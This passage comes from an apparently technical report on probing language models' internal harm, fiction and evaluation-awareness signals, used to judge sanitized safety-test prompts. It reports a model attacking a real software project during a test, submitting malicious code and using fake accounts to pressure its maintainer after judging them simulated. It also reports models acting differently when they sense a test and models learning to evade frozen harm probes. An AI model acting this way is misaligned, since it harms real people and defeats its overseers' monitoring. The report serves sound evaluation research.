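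These results also count against the idea that models represent only the style of harmful requests. Wu and Wei's probes improved steadily with model size, whereas a classifier that only counts words would do equally well whichever model processed them. Larger models must therefore make some difference between the two kinds of prompt easier for a probe to detect. The probes may be detecting the harm of the whole request, or larger models may represent the few changed words better.

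Some of the remaining signal may come from how Claude wrote the harmful and harmless requests. About 5% of the harmful requests seemed too mild. If the probe could not tell these from harmless ones, its error could not fall below about 0.026, but the error for the 72B model appears to be lower. The mild requests may still differ from their harmless counterparts in ways that matter, or the probe may have learned small habits in Claude's writing from hundreds of thousands of examples.

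Extra text around a request made harm harder to detect. For their jailbreak dataset, Wu and Wei wrapped both requests in each general-harm pair in the same text, such as role-play instructions. They also encoded about one request in five so that the words were not in plain text. The 7B model's probe needed only 920 labels to reach an AUROC of 0.90 on the bare requests, but it never reached 0.90 on the jailbreak dataset, even with a million labels. If an evaluator wraps a sanitized prompt in a long story, a low harm score could partly reflect this difficulty.

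### Correcting the retention figure

Using harmless twins as the baseline also changes how much of the harm score a sanitized prompt appears to keep. In the previous section's invented example, real hazardous prompts averaged 10 and sanitized ones 8.5. Retention fell from 85% to 62.5% when the baseline was the average score of broadly similar harmless prompts instead of zero.

Those prompts matched the hazardous ones only as a group. Suppose the evaluator now writes a harmless twin for each real prompt, changing as few words as she can, and the twins average 7. Then

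*retention = (8.5 − 7) / (10 − 7) = 50%*

The real prompts still score 10 points and the sanitized ones 8.5. But a harmless request with nearly the same wording scores 7, so only the other 3 points of the real prompts' score can reflect harm, and the sanitized prompts keep half of those.

The correction also shows that the 2-point margin in the earlier equivalence test was too generous. A sanitized prompt could lose two thirds of the 3 points that matter on the 0-to-10 scale and still fall within the margin.

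A smaller denominator makes the percentage less stable. If the twins averaged 8 instead of 7, retention would be 25%. The evaluator should therefore report the scores and a confidence interval alongside any percentage.

This calculation also assumes that one twin is a fair baseline for both versions of the request. Sanitizing usually changes the wording, so the sanitized prompt needs a twin of its own. The question about baker's yeast could serve as the twin of the real pathogen question, and one about an invented yeast as the twin of the fictionalized version. The comparison then becomes

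*retention = (sanitized prompt − its twin) / (real prompt − its twin)*

If the twins of the sanitized prompts average 5, retention is (8.5 − 5) / (10 − 7), or about 117%. In that case, the sanitized prompts have lost none of the harm signal, and their lower scores come entirely from the change in wording. If their twins average 8, retention is 17%. The second set of twins can therefore reverse the conclusion, and it is easy to add because the prompts are harmless.

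Researchers should also fit the harmfulness direction on matched pairs, in which each harmful prompt has a harmless partner with most of the same words. The shared words contribute to both the harmful and harmless averages, so subtracting one average from the other largely cancels their effect.

### Control tasks and other checks

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that identified the part of speech of each word. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels follow no linguistic rule, so the probe has to memorise which word goes with which label. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

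*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the network could have memorised most of its answers. This is a good reason to prefer simple probes for harm as well.

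For harm, the random labels should follow whatever cue the evaluator suspects the probe of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) provides a useful example. It trains probes to predict whether activations from a given point in a model's reasoning will help the model reach the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from earlier points help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, which position alone could not explain.

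An evaluator could shuffle the harmful and harmless labels among prompts that share a sentence template, then fit a control probe to the shuffled labels. If each template has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the control probe should stay near an AUROC of 0.5 on new prompts, so a probe trained on the true labels that does no better is not detecting harm.

A probe that had learned the style of AdvBench, and not harm, could still be very selective, because style is a real and simple pattern that needs no memorising. High selectivity is therefore weaker evidence than it is sometimes taken to be. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes it as a sign that the activations encode the property in question. Low selectivity can also be hard to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method scored 74.48% on random labels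 and so looked the least selective, although the researchers' other tests suggested the opposite. They questioned the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe and not from information in the activations.

Wu and Wei ran no control tasks. Their minimal pairs deal with shared wording more directly than control tasks would, but their larger probe has about 100,000 weights on a 7B model, so a control task would still be a useful check for memorisation.

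A comparison between real and sanitized prompts needs several controls because each one detects a different shortcut:

| Control | Shortcut it can detect | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that sees only words, length and punctuation | Surface differences between the two sets | It separates them about as well as the probe |
| A harmless twin for each version of the request | Shared wording and sentence structure | A twin scores close to its harmful partner |
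| Harmless questions with alarming words | Trigger words | They score as high as harmful requests |
| Reworded harmful requests | Familiar phrasing | The score falls although the request is the same |
| A collection left out of the fitting | The style of one dataset | Its harmful prompts no longer rank above harmless ones |
| A control task | Memorising | The probe does nearly as well on random labels |

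If the word-only classifier can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, the evaluator can filter her prompts instead of writing new ones. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) started with 161,430 harmful prompts and repeatedly kept the half that a word-based classifier found hardest to tell apart from harmless ones, until the classifier could no longer separate the two sets. Filtering works for large public collections but is impractical for a few dozen restricted prompts, each of which needs an individually written counterpart.

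Those twins may have to stay restricted too. A close twin repeats most of the original prompt, so a reader may be able to guess the few missing words. If the question itself contains hazardous information, the evaluator has to remove that information before sharing the twin, and each removal makes the twin a less close match to the original.

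## Whether the model registers a prompt as a test or as fiction

Two prompts with the same harm score can still get different answers, because the model may also register features that the score can miss, such as that a request looks like a test or that the organism in it does not exist.

Suppose a model's tendency to refuse depends on two readings,

*refusal tendency = harm score − 0.5 × fiction score*

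and the model refuses whenever the result is above 7. (The formula and numbers are invented.) The real pathogen question has a harm score of 10 and a fiction score of 1, which gives 9.5, so the model refuses. The question about the invented organism also has a harm score of 10, but its fiction score is 9. The result is 5.5 and the model answers.

A model that registers a prompt as a test may become stricter or more permissive. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined Qwen3-32B's written reasoning on a safety dataset. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of its abilities than when it treated the prompt as a test of its limits. *Do LLMs comply differently during tests?* steered models towards registering prompts as tests. One model then reasoned that the user's context was an exercise, "so it's safe to create it in the scenario".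 A sanitized prompt could easily lead to the same reasoning.

### Probes for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Asking a model whether a prompt looks like a test may itself suggest that it is one, so *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) uses the activations of Llama 3.3 70B instead. The simplest training set consists of questions such as whether the model knows it is undergoing an evaluation. Each question appears twice, once followed by the answer "yes" and once by "no". The probe's direction is the average activation at answers that indicate testing minus the average at answers that indicate deployment. A new prompt's score is the mean projection of its tokens' activations onto this direction.

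The team trained probes on six datasets at each of the model's 80 layers and kept the best layer for each dataset. On a public dataset that labels prompts as tests or deployment, the six selected probes had AUROCs between 0.642 and 0.829. The simple yes-or-no probe reached 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for prompt length alone. The probe scores are probably a little high, because the team chose the layers by their scores on that same dataset, and the top probe was also trained on it.

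The team then applied the yes-or-no probe to four sets of prompts that researchers use to test models for deception. It classified 37% of the prompts in one set as tests, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model may already register such prompts as artificial. But the probe also wrongly classified as tests some real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems. The prompts it classified as tests often had more structure and formatting, so it may have been responding to the layout.

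The signal also had little effect on behaviour in the one experiment that tested this. The team told the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while a sentence in the prompt about being deployed recovered 83%. This is weak evidence that the signal has no effect on behaviour, because the model was following an instruction to do badly, and whether it registered a test may not have mattered.

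### Model size and written reasoning

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models register tests more strongly, a pattern that could let an evaluator estimate the problem from a model's size. It applied Nguyen's method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that the distance of the best AUROC from 0.5 grew with size as a power law. The analysis left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, on the grounds that they might have seen evaluation data in training.

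*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) restored Qwen to the comparison and tested more sizes within each family. In Qwen2.5, the AUROC rose from 0.711 in the smallest model to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, then fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily with size, from 0.756 to 0.586. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorised the test prompts. The earlier study used Gemma 3, so the results don't conflict directly, but a power law that holds for all families now looks unlikely.

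The layer where the probe worked best also differed between models. It was almost the last layer in Qwen2.5 3B, but only about 2% of the way through the 14B model. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the whole context in a more abstract form that is available earlier. A simpler and seemingly more likely explanation is that the 14B probe is detecting individual words, because a model has combined very little information across tokens that early in the network.

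Internal readings also match poorly with models' own answers. Manek asked each model to classify the same prompts as tests or deployment. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest probe AUROC, 0.873, but only 50.8% of its usable answers were right, about the same as guessing.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compares models' activations with what they write unprompted. The researchers built a direction in activation space from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presents it as coming from a real user and the other as coming from an evaluator. In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the direction separated an honesty benchmark from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Another model graded the six models' outputs from 0 to 3 for signs that they had registered a test, and at least 93.9% of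 each model's outputs got a 0.

Across individual prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and the grade stayed below 0.19. In four of the six models, a random direction correlated more strongly with the grade. A strong correlation would have been hard to find with so few grades above 0, but the result still means that an evaluator cannot conclude that a model registered no test just because it didn't mention one. Steering gave a clearer result, since pushing activations towards the evaluation side raised the average grade by about 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 points in three models. The direction can therefore affect what a model writes.

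*Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts* reports a similar mismatch in behaviour. Across six models, a prompt's framing as evaluation or deployment predicted changes in refusal more reliably than mentions of testing in the models' reasoning did.

### Devbunova's test of format and context

Benchmark prompts tend to look like exam questions and real users' prompts tend to look like chat, so a probe can separate them by layout alone. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested for this by varying context (whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use) separately from format (whether it has a rigid benchmark layout or is free-form).

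Devbunova assembled a set of prompts for each of the four combinations. Tests in benchmark format came from standard benchmarks, and examples of ordinary use in free form came from the first messages of shared ChatGPT conversations. For ordinary use in benchmark format, Devbunova had the model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite users' messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. Free-form tests were the hardest to find, so Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from a conversation benchmark as a substitute.

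Devbunova trained two probes on Llama 3.1 8B. The first was trained in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark tests from free-form chat, with the two sets matched for length. The second was trained on all four sets, so that a prompt's format no longer predicted its label. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

| Context | Format | Usual training | Training on all four sets |
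|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test | Free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use | Free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe classified 94.5% of the reformatted user messages as tests and missed every free-form test, so it was sorting prompts by format. Results at other layers were almost the same. Rewriting users' messages in a formal academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was not responding to the style of the language.

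Training on all four sets cut the error on reformatted messages to 7.2%, which shows that the activations contain something besides format that separates the groups. It is less certain that this is context. The second probe's test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it could have learned to recognise each source. The opening line of a dialogue also contains little to indicate that it belongs to a test. A stronger check would use free-form tests from a source absent from the probe's training data.

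Neither of Devbunova's probes classified any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench as a test. Nguyen and colleagues' probe flagged most of the deception prompts they tried, but the two teams used different prompts, probes and models, so the results do not necessarily conflict. The deception sets contain scenarios and scripted conversations, while AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of short requests that look nothing like the exam questions used to train Devbunova's probes. The 0% figure shows that these requests do not resemble exams to the model, but the model may still register them as safety tests in a way neither probe could detect.

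### The same design for sanitized prompts

An evaluator can adapt Devbunova's design by replacing context with harm and format with sanitization. The theft example from earlier fills the four cells:

| | Real setting | Invented setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | How do I open the brass padlock on my neighbour's shed so I can take his bicycle? | How do I undo the tide-knot on my neighbour's shed so I can take his bicycle? |
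| Harmless | How do I open the brass padlock on my own shed so I can take out my bicycle? | How do I undo the tide-knot on my own shed so I can take out my bicycle? |

A harm probe trained only on invented harmful prompts and real harmless ones could tell them apart by detecting invented content instead of harm. Testing it on the bottom-right cell would reveal this, because the probe would flag a harmless question about the invented tide-knot, much as Devbunova's first probe flagged ordinary messages in exam format.

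With equal numbers of prompts in every cell, she can fit two directions from the same activations:

*harm direction = average of the harmful row − average of the harmless row*

*fiction direction = average of the invented column − average of the real column*

Each row contains as many invented prompts as real ones, so any constant effect of invention cancels out of the harm direction. Harm cancels out of the fiction direction in the same way. She can then score every prompt on both directions and look for pairs that match on harm but differ on fiction. She should fit the directions on one kind of invention, such as imaginary places, and check them on another, such as imaginary organisms, to avoid the weakness in Devbunova's second test.

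She can't simply reuse an evaluation-awareness probe for this, because fiction and tests don't always overlap: a novelist's question about an imaginary plague isn't a test, and an exam question about a real bacterium isn't fiction. The probes described above separate tests from ordinary use, so their results are little evidence of how a model represents an invented organism. An odd invented name could also make a prompt look like a test, in which case the two signals would occur together.

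To test whether fiction changes the model's answer, a researcher could steer along the fiction direction while the model reads the invented prompt, since a difference in fiction scores would not prove it. If reducing the fiction signal makes the model refuse without changing the harm score, the signal probably helped produce the original answer. Steering along random directions at the same strength would show whether any disturbance has that effect.

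### The safe-to-dangerous shift

Evaluators could instead try to make tests so realistic that a model cannot recognise them. Anthropic rewrote the scenarios in its automated testing tool to make them more plausible and added a classifier for realism, and both changes lowered the rate of evaluation awareness.

There may be a limit to how realistic a test can be. Evaluators have to keep tests safe, so they restrict what the model can do, whereas a useful deployment gives the model some power to affect the world and therefore to cause harm. Researchers call this difference the safe-to-dangerous shift. A capable model disposed to misbehave could look for signs that real harm was possible and behave well until it found them. It would need to recognise only a few deployments in which misbehaving would be worthwhile.

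The shift also makes evaluation awareness hard to measure. Developers cannot observe how a model behaves in deployment without deploying it, and they don't want to deploy it until they trust it. Probes have the same problem, because checking that a probe separates tests from deployment requires activations from real deployment.

*Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* proposes a partial solution in which people take the model's place. A trusted team works in two kinds of environment, one that imitates an evaluation and one with the real access a deployment would give, and tries to tell them apart. The team can also train a classifier on labelled records of its work. If neither the team nor the classifier can distinguish the environments, a model with roughly the skills of a human expert probably couldn't either.

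The proposers accept that it would be expensive and would not work for AI far beyond human ability. They also see a gap in it, because language models can infer a lot about a text's origin from small clues and might use them to decide where to look next, which the human team could not do. One reader objected that a model needs only one convincing opportunity, and that among a billion deployments, some will look less like a test than anything in a much smaller set of evaluations.

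Another suggestion is to run a series of tests, from obviously artificial to highly realistic, and see where the model stops recognising them as tests. A model could defeat this by pretending not to recognise the realistic ones, although that would be harder than recognising them.

The argument applies differently to a single question, which gives the model no environment to explore. When a vetted team gives a model a genuinely dangerous prompt, secure storage makes the test safe, and nothing in the prompt reveals this. A sanitized prompt is safe because of its wording, which the model can read. The evaluator can't remove this difference without making the prompt dangerous again, so she has to find out whether the model's response depends on it.

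### The UK AI Security Institute's replay

An incident in July 2026 let researchers test whether a model's behaviour depended on what it had been told was real. During a cybersecurity evaluation by AISI, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project unrelated to its task. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated.

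In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (October 2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident with simulated tools, so that nothing the model did could reach the internet. They cut off the original record just before the model submitted the malicious code and had the model summarise its work, as it normally would in a long task. They then added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person and that the model was working on the real internet. From each edited summary, they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

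After about four edits, most of the model's answers described an attack as harmful and outside the task, but with all 16 edits it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would hurt real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. Models mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked.

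Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because they kept a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may be motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. In its own review of other incidents, Anthropic similarly found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

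If that is right, a model's statement that a request is only fiction may not explain why it answered. The distilled model that described a story about an invented virus as acceptable might also have answered a question about a real virus, with a different justification. Evaluators should therefore not dismiss a harmful answer to a sanitized prompt because the model described the scenario as invented. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly recommend treating bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence, even when the model describes its surroundings as not real.

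Another possible explanation for the replay's result is that Mythos 5 repeated text from the summary when asked about the maintainer, while still registering signs of a simulation as it worked. The replay was also a simulation, and the 16 edits existed only as text in that summary. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its results.

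Behaviour alone cannot separate these explanations, and the study did not examine activations. A probe that distinguishes real from simulated surroundings might separate them if it were applied both when the model answers the direct question and when it prepares the attack. If both readings indicated a real target, the model would have attacked despite registering that the target was real. If the reading changed to "simulated" as the attack began, the model's answer would have been a poor guide to what it registered while it worked.

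## How far internal harmfulness predicts what the model does

An evaluator can use harm scores to predict a model's answers only if the model uses the information that the probe reads, and it may not. The models in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* accepted some requests that they represented as harmful, and Llorente-Saguer's small models could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones after losing their refusal direction. To find out what a model does with a harm signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the output changes.

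### Information that a model holds but does not use

A probe can read information that the model never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step needs. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a task with several competing variables. The researchers trained a linear probe on a model's last-layer activations from trials where it had named the wrong value. The probe recovered the right value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

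Ravichander and colleagues found in 2021 that probes could read properties that a model did not need for its task, and *Before the Choice* (2026) traces the problem to their work. A harm probe could also be reading such a property. Nearly all text about weapons differs from text about gardening, so a model that learns to predict text will probably represent the difference even if no one trains it to refuse.

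### What steering, ablation and interchange each add

Steering shows whether a direction can change the output, but the researcher chooses the strength, and strong enough steering may produce activations that no real prompt would. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the reply inversion task and found that steering along the harmfulness direction changed 33% of the answers from Qwen2.5 14B and 23% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. In a stricter version for Llama, which compared the harmfulness direction with random directions at matched strength, steering along the harmfulness direction changed no answers.

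Ablation tests whether a model needs a direction by removing it. Arditi and colleagues relied on both methods when they called the refusal direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. But the result of ablation can depend on how the researcher removes the direction. When Reblitz-Richardson edited the weights of Olmo 3 7B so that one layer could no longer write the refusal direction, refusals of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero. Erasing the direction from a nearby layer's output while the model ran raised refusals from 62% to 78%. Of the 100 requests, the model refused 33 that it had previously answered and answered 17 that it had previously refused. An evaluator who erased a harmfulness direction and saw no drop in refusals therefore couldn't be sure that the model had not been using it.

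An interchange intervention replaces some of the activations in the model's run on one prompt with those from its run on another. The new values come from a real prompt, so they are more realistic than those produced by an arbitrary change, and the size of the intervention is set by the difference between the two prompts' activations. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes this as measuring an indirect effect, which is the part of an input's influence on the output that passes through a chosen location in the network.

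Researchers usually express the result as a share of the whole difference between the two prompts. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses a version of this formula:

*effect = (L_patched − L_original) / (L_source − L_original)*

*L* is the model's preference for refusing, measured as the score of its most probable refusal word minus the score of its most probable complying word. *L_original* comes from the prompt that receives the copied part, *L_source* from the prompt that supplies it, and *L_patched* from the run with the copied part in place. An effect of 0 means that the copied part did not change *L*, and an effect of 1 means that it accounts for the whole difference in *L* between the two prompts.

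### From an alarming word to a refusal

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, used this method to trace what happens between a harmful word and a refusal. They studied attention heads, the units inside each layer that move information from one token to another, in six chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The two prompts in each pair differed by one word, such as "bomb" in one and "model" in the other. They labelled a head a detection head if it attended more to the harmful word than to the harmless one, and a refusal head if its output pushed the model towards refusing.

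They then swapped only the detection heads' output between the two prompts in each pair. In five of the models, giving the harmful prompt the harmless prompt's detection output removed 20% to 35% of the difference in what the refusal heads wrote. Giving the harmless prompt the harmful prompt's detection output had a larger effect, at 39% to 71%. So detection does affect refusal through these heads in these models, but much of the influence takes other routes, and refusal seems easier to switch on than off.

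Llama 3 8B was the exception, with effects of only 0.7% and 18%. Yet doubling the strength of its detection heads raised its rate of safe responses to one kind of attack from 72% to 97%, while the same change in Guanaco 7B raised the rate only from 6% to 8%. Measuring how much a model relies on these heads can therefore give different results depending on whether their strength is doubled or a realistic swap is used. Strengthening detection also helps little in a model that doesn't refuse the prompts it detects as harmful.

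Chu and colleagues chose these heads because they respond when a word is changed, so the heads may detect alarming vocabulary more than harmful requests. Fictionalized prompts replace that vocabulary. If a refusal depends partly on heads that react to a pathogen's name, an invented name may leave them inactive even though other parts of the model represent the request as harmful.

### The widening interchange test on Olmo

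Reblitz-Richardson asked how much of what a model represents about right and wrong affects its decision to refuse. The test used matched pairs of requests with similar wording but opposite moral character. In one illustrative pair, the first request asks for help embezzling an employer's funds without getting caught. The second, which this report calls a harmless twin, asks for help handling the funds honestly and keeping clean records.

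The main experiment used Olmo 3 7B and compared two readings at the point where the chat format hands over to the model's answer. One was the projection onto the refusal direction. The other was the projection onto a judgment direction, which separates cases where the model is about to approve of something from cases where it is about to disapprove. For each pair, the experiment had three steps:

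1. Copy the activations from one request's run into the run of its twin, and record how far each reading moves.
2. Repeat the copy with only the part of the activations that lies along the most important moral directions, taken from contrasts between moral and neutral text.
3. Widen the copied part from one moral direction to three, eight and sixteen, and calculate what share of the full movement each copy reproduces.

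| Moral directions copied | Share of the effect on refusal | Share of the effect on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Copying more directions kept increasing the shift in the judgment reading, but the shift in the refusal reading stopped growing after three. Copying random directions had almost no effect on either. Copying the harmfulness direction alone reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, at least as much as all sixteen moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in Olmo depends on a narrow harm signal, while moral judgment depends on much more of what the model represents.

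The model's training history makes this plausible. Its moral directions formed during pretraining, and later training mostly rotated them. The refusal direction comes largely from the later training, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest counterpart in the base model. Refusal training seems to have added a new mechanism, which did not have to use everything the model already represented.

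For comparing harm scores, the 0.33 matters more than the contrast with moral judgment. If one harmfulness direction accounts for a third of the effect on refusal, something else accounts for the other two thirds. Some of that may be harm that a single direction misses, and some may be wording, since the paired requests differ by several words. Either way, two prompts with identical harm scores would match on only a minority of what affects refusal in this model.

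The evidence for the contrast is fairly limited. It rests on 42 pairs, 23 from the original run and 19 from a replication that was indeterminate on its own. Reblitz-Richardson gives only one interval for the difference between judgment and refusal, −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero, and estimates that settling the question would take about 140 pairs. The contrast also depends on the layer. The table shows results from layer 16, but at layer 12 the shares were much closer, at 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment.

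The refusal reading is also an internal projection, not a count of actual refusals. Olmo refused only about 17% of the requests rated most harmful on a separate severity scale, so there were few refusals to check the projection against.

### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

The same approach gave different results in other models.

| Model | Refusal: moral directions | Refusal: harmfulness direction alone | Judgment: moral directions |
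|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | 0.38 | About 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

In Llama, moral content affected refusal about as much as it affected moral judgment. Removing Llama's refusal direction also cut its moral judgment accuracy on 48 scenarios from 75% to 60%, which fits the idea that refusal and judgment share content. Qwen fell in between. Its refusal depended on more than the harmfulness direction, but with only 19 pairs, Reblitz-Richardson could not tell whether refusal drew on less moral content than judgment did.

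Llama also appears to compute its refusal early. At layer 16, copying harmful content into a milder request raised the refusal reading. Copying the milder content into the harmful request had no clear effect at that layer, though it lowered refusal at earlier layers. An evaluator who tried the second copy only at layer 16 might conclude that harm plays no part in Llama's refusals, even though the model had already used the information by then.

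Reblitz-Richardson did not run the interchange test on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, so the evidence that its refusals depend on harm is correlational. During the model's reasoning, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.49 to the harmfulness direction and 0.13 to moral content unrelated to harm. In a more informative experiment, Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments into the model's reasoning. An argument that a benign request would assist a harmful act made the model refuse in all seven cases. An argument that a harmful request was legitimate made it comply in six of ten cases, and in five of ten when the test was repeated.

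These samples are tiny, but they show that a reasoning model can reverse its decision after it has read the prompt. A fictional setting gives a model an argument for complying, like the one the distilled model wrote about its invented virus. Two prompts could therefore have equal harm scores at the end of the instruction but get different answers, because only one leads the model to argue that the request is acceptable.

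### Training a model against a harm probe

Another way to test the link between harm signals and behaviour is to train a model until the signal changes, then check whether its behaviour has changed too. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, trained models that lacked refusal behaviour so that a harm probe would classify their answers as harmless. When the probe was frozen (kept unchanged during training), the models learned to shift their activations across its boundary and kept giving harmful answers. A new probe could still detect harm just as well as before.

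*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses the same design to train Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusal direction removed. The researchers scored answers to 100 harmful requests with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). When the probes were frozen, they stopped flagging anything and the training penalty fell to zero, but the harmfulness of the answers stayed above 0.40.

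Harmful compliance fell substantially when the researchers kept refitting the probes during training so that they tracked the harm signal as it moved. But at most 1% of the models' responses were explicit refusals. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained Llama wrote that a "bomb" dish is an exceptionally tasty one and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other responses were broken text, especially from Mistral.

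New probes could separate harmful from harmless text about as well in the retrained models (AUROC 0.85 to 0.90) as in the original models (0.88 and 0.89), even though the original models gave harmful answers and the retrained ones mostly did not. How well a probe can detect harm inside a model is thus a poor guide to how the model will behave. These probes read activations from answers, not requests, so the comparison with harm scores for prompts is indirect.

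A frozen probe could also make a sanitized prompt look like a good match when it is not. Suppose a developer trains a model to score low on a harm probe, then uses the same probe to compare real and sanitized prompts. Both might score low because the model has learned to keep its activations on the harmless side, so their scores would match regardless of the prompts' content. Fitting a new direction after training would avoid this.

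A grader that looks for phrases like "I can't help" would count the fajita recipe as compliance, although it gives no dangerous help. Anyone relating harm scores to behaviour therefore has to decide in advance whether to measure refusals or harmful answers.

### Equally safe answers from different training histories

Models that behave alike can also differ inside. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) created such models from three sizes of Qwen1.5. They trained one copy of each model on safe responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained another copy first on harmful responses to the same prompts, then on the same safe responses. Afterwards, average attack success (the share of 320 HarmBench requests that got a harmful answer) was below 0.5% for every copy.

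The team used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation in a middle layer would affect the model's final output and gives the result as a ranked list of words. They took the top 20 words at several layers and at four points in each response to 800 harmful prompts. Another language model judged which words named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it. In one case, "phishing" appeared in the lists while the model was refusing a request. After being retrained on 200 harmful examples, the model used the word in an unsafe answer to the same request.

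The copies with a harmful past had slightly more of these words. The team then retrained both copies on the same harmful examples and measured how quickly safety broke down.

| Model | Extra hazardous words per list of 20 (95% interval) | Attack success after 200 harmful examples: safety training only | Attack success after 200 harmful examples: harmful training first | Gap after 1,000 examples, in points |
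|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 0.11 (0.07 to 0.15) | 18.5% | 25.4% | 2.7 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) | 32.9% | 44.8% | 0.5 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.10 (0.03 to 0.17) | 43.3% | 47.3% | 5.7 |

The internal differences are small, roughly one additional hazardous word in every ten lists, and the intervals come from a single training run per model. The differences also depend on the lens, and there was no difference in the smallest model with a simpler lens that skips the Jacobian step. The behavioural gap after 200 examples was clear in the 4B model, at about 12 points, but had almost disappeared by 800. In the 7B model the gap was only 4 points, smaller than the 7 or 8 points by which results for the same condition varied between training runs.

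The table does not establish that hidden hazardous concepts make a model easier to corrupt, because the earlier harmful training could have caused both the internal and the behavioural differences independently. The sizes of the two gaps also don't correspond. All three models had nearly the same internal gap, but their behavioural gaps after 200 examples ranged from 4 to 12 points. Yang and colleagues describe a further test of whether the internal gap for each type of hazard predicts the later behavioural gap, but they give no coefficient for it. The results cover only three sizes of one older model family, so it is unclear how general the pattern is.

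The study shows that two models can refuse the same requests and still differ in a way that matters later. Someone who tests only behaviour would treat the two copies as interchangeable, but an internal comparison of prompts on one copy might not hold for the other, even if their refusal rates are identical.

### A score for the mismatch between words and activations

DeLeeuw's hackathon study, BioRefusalAudit, tried to put a number on the gap between what a model says and what happens inside it. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features of which only a few are active at once. DeLeeuw grouped features into five categories: biological content, hazardous vocabulary, refusal, hedging and deception. The divergence score is

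*D = 1 − cos(f, Tᵀs)*

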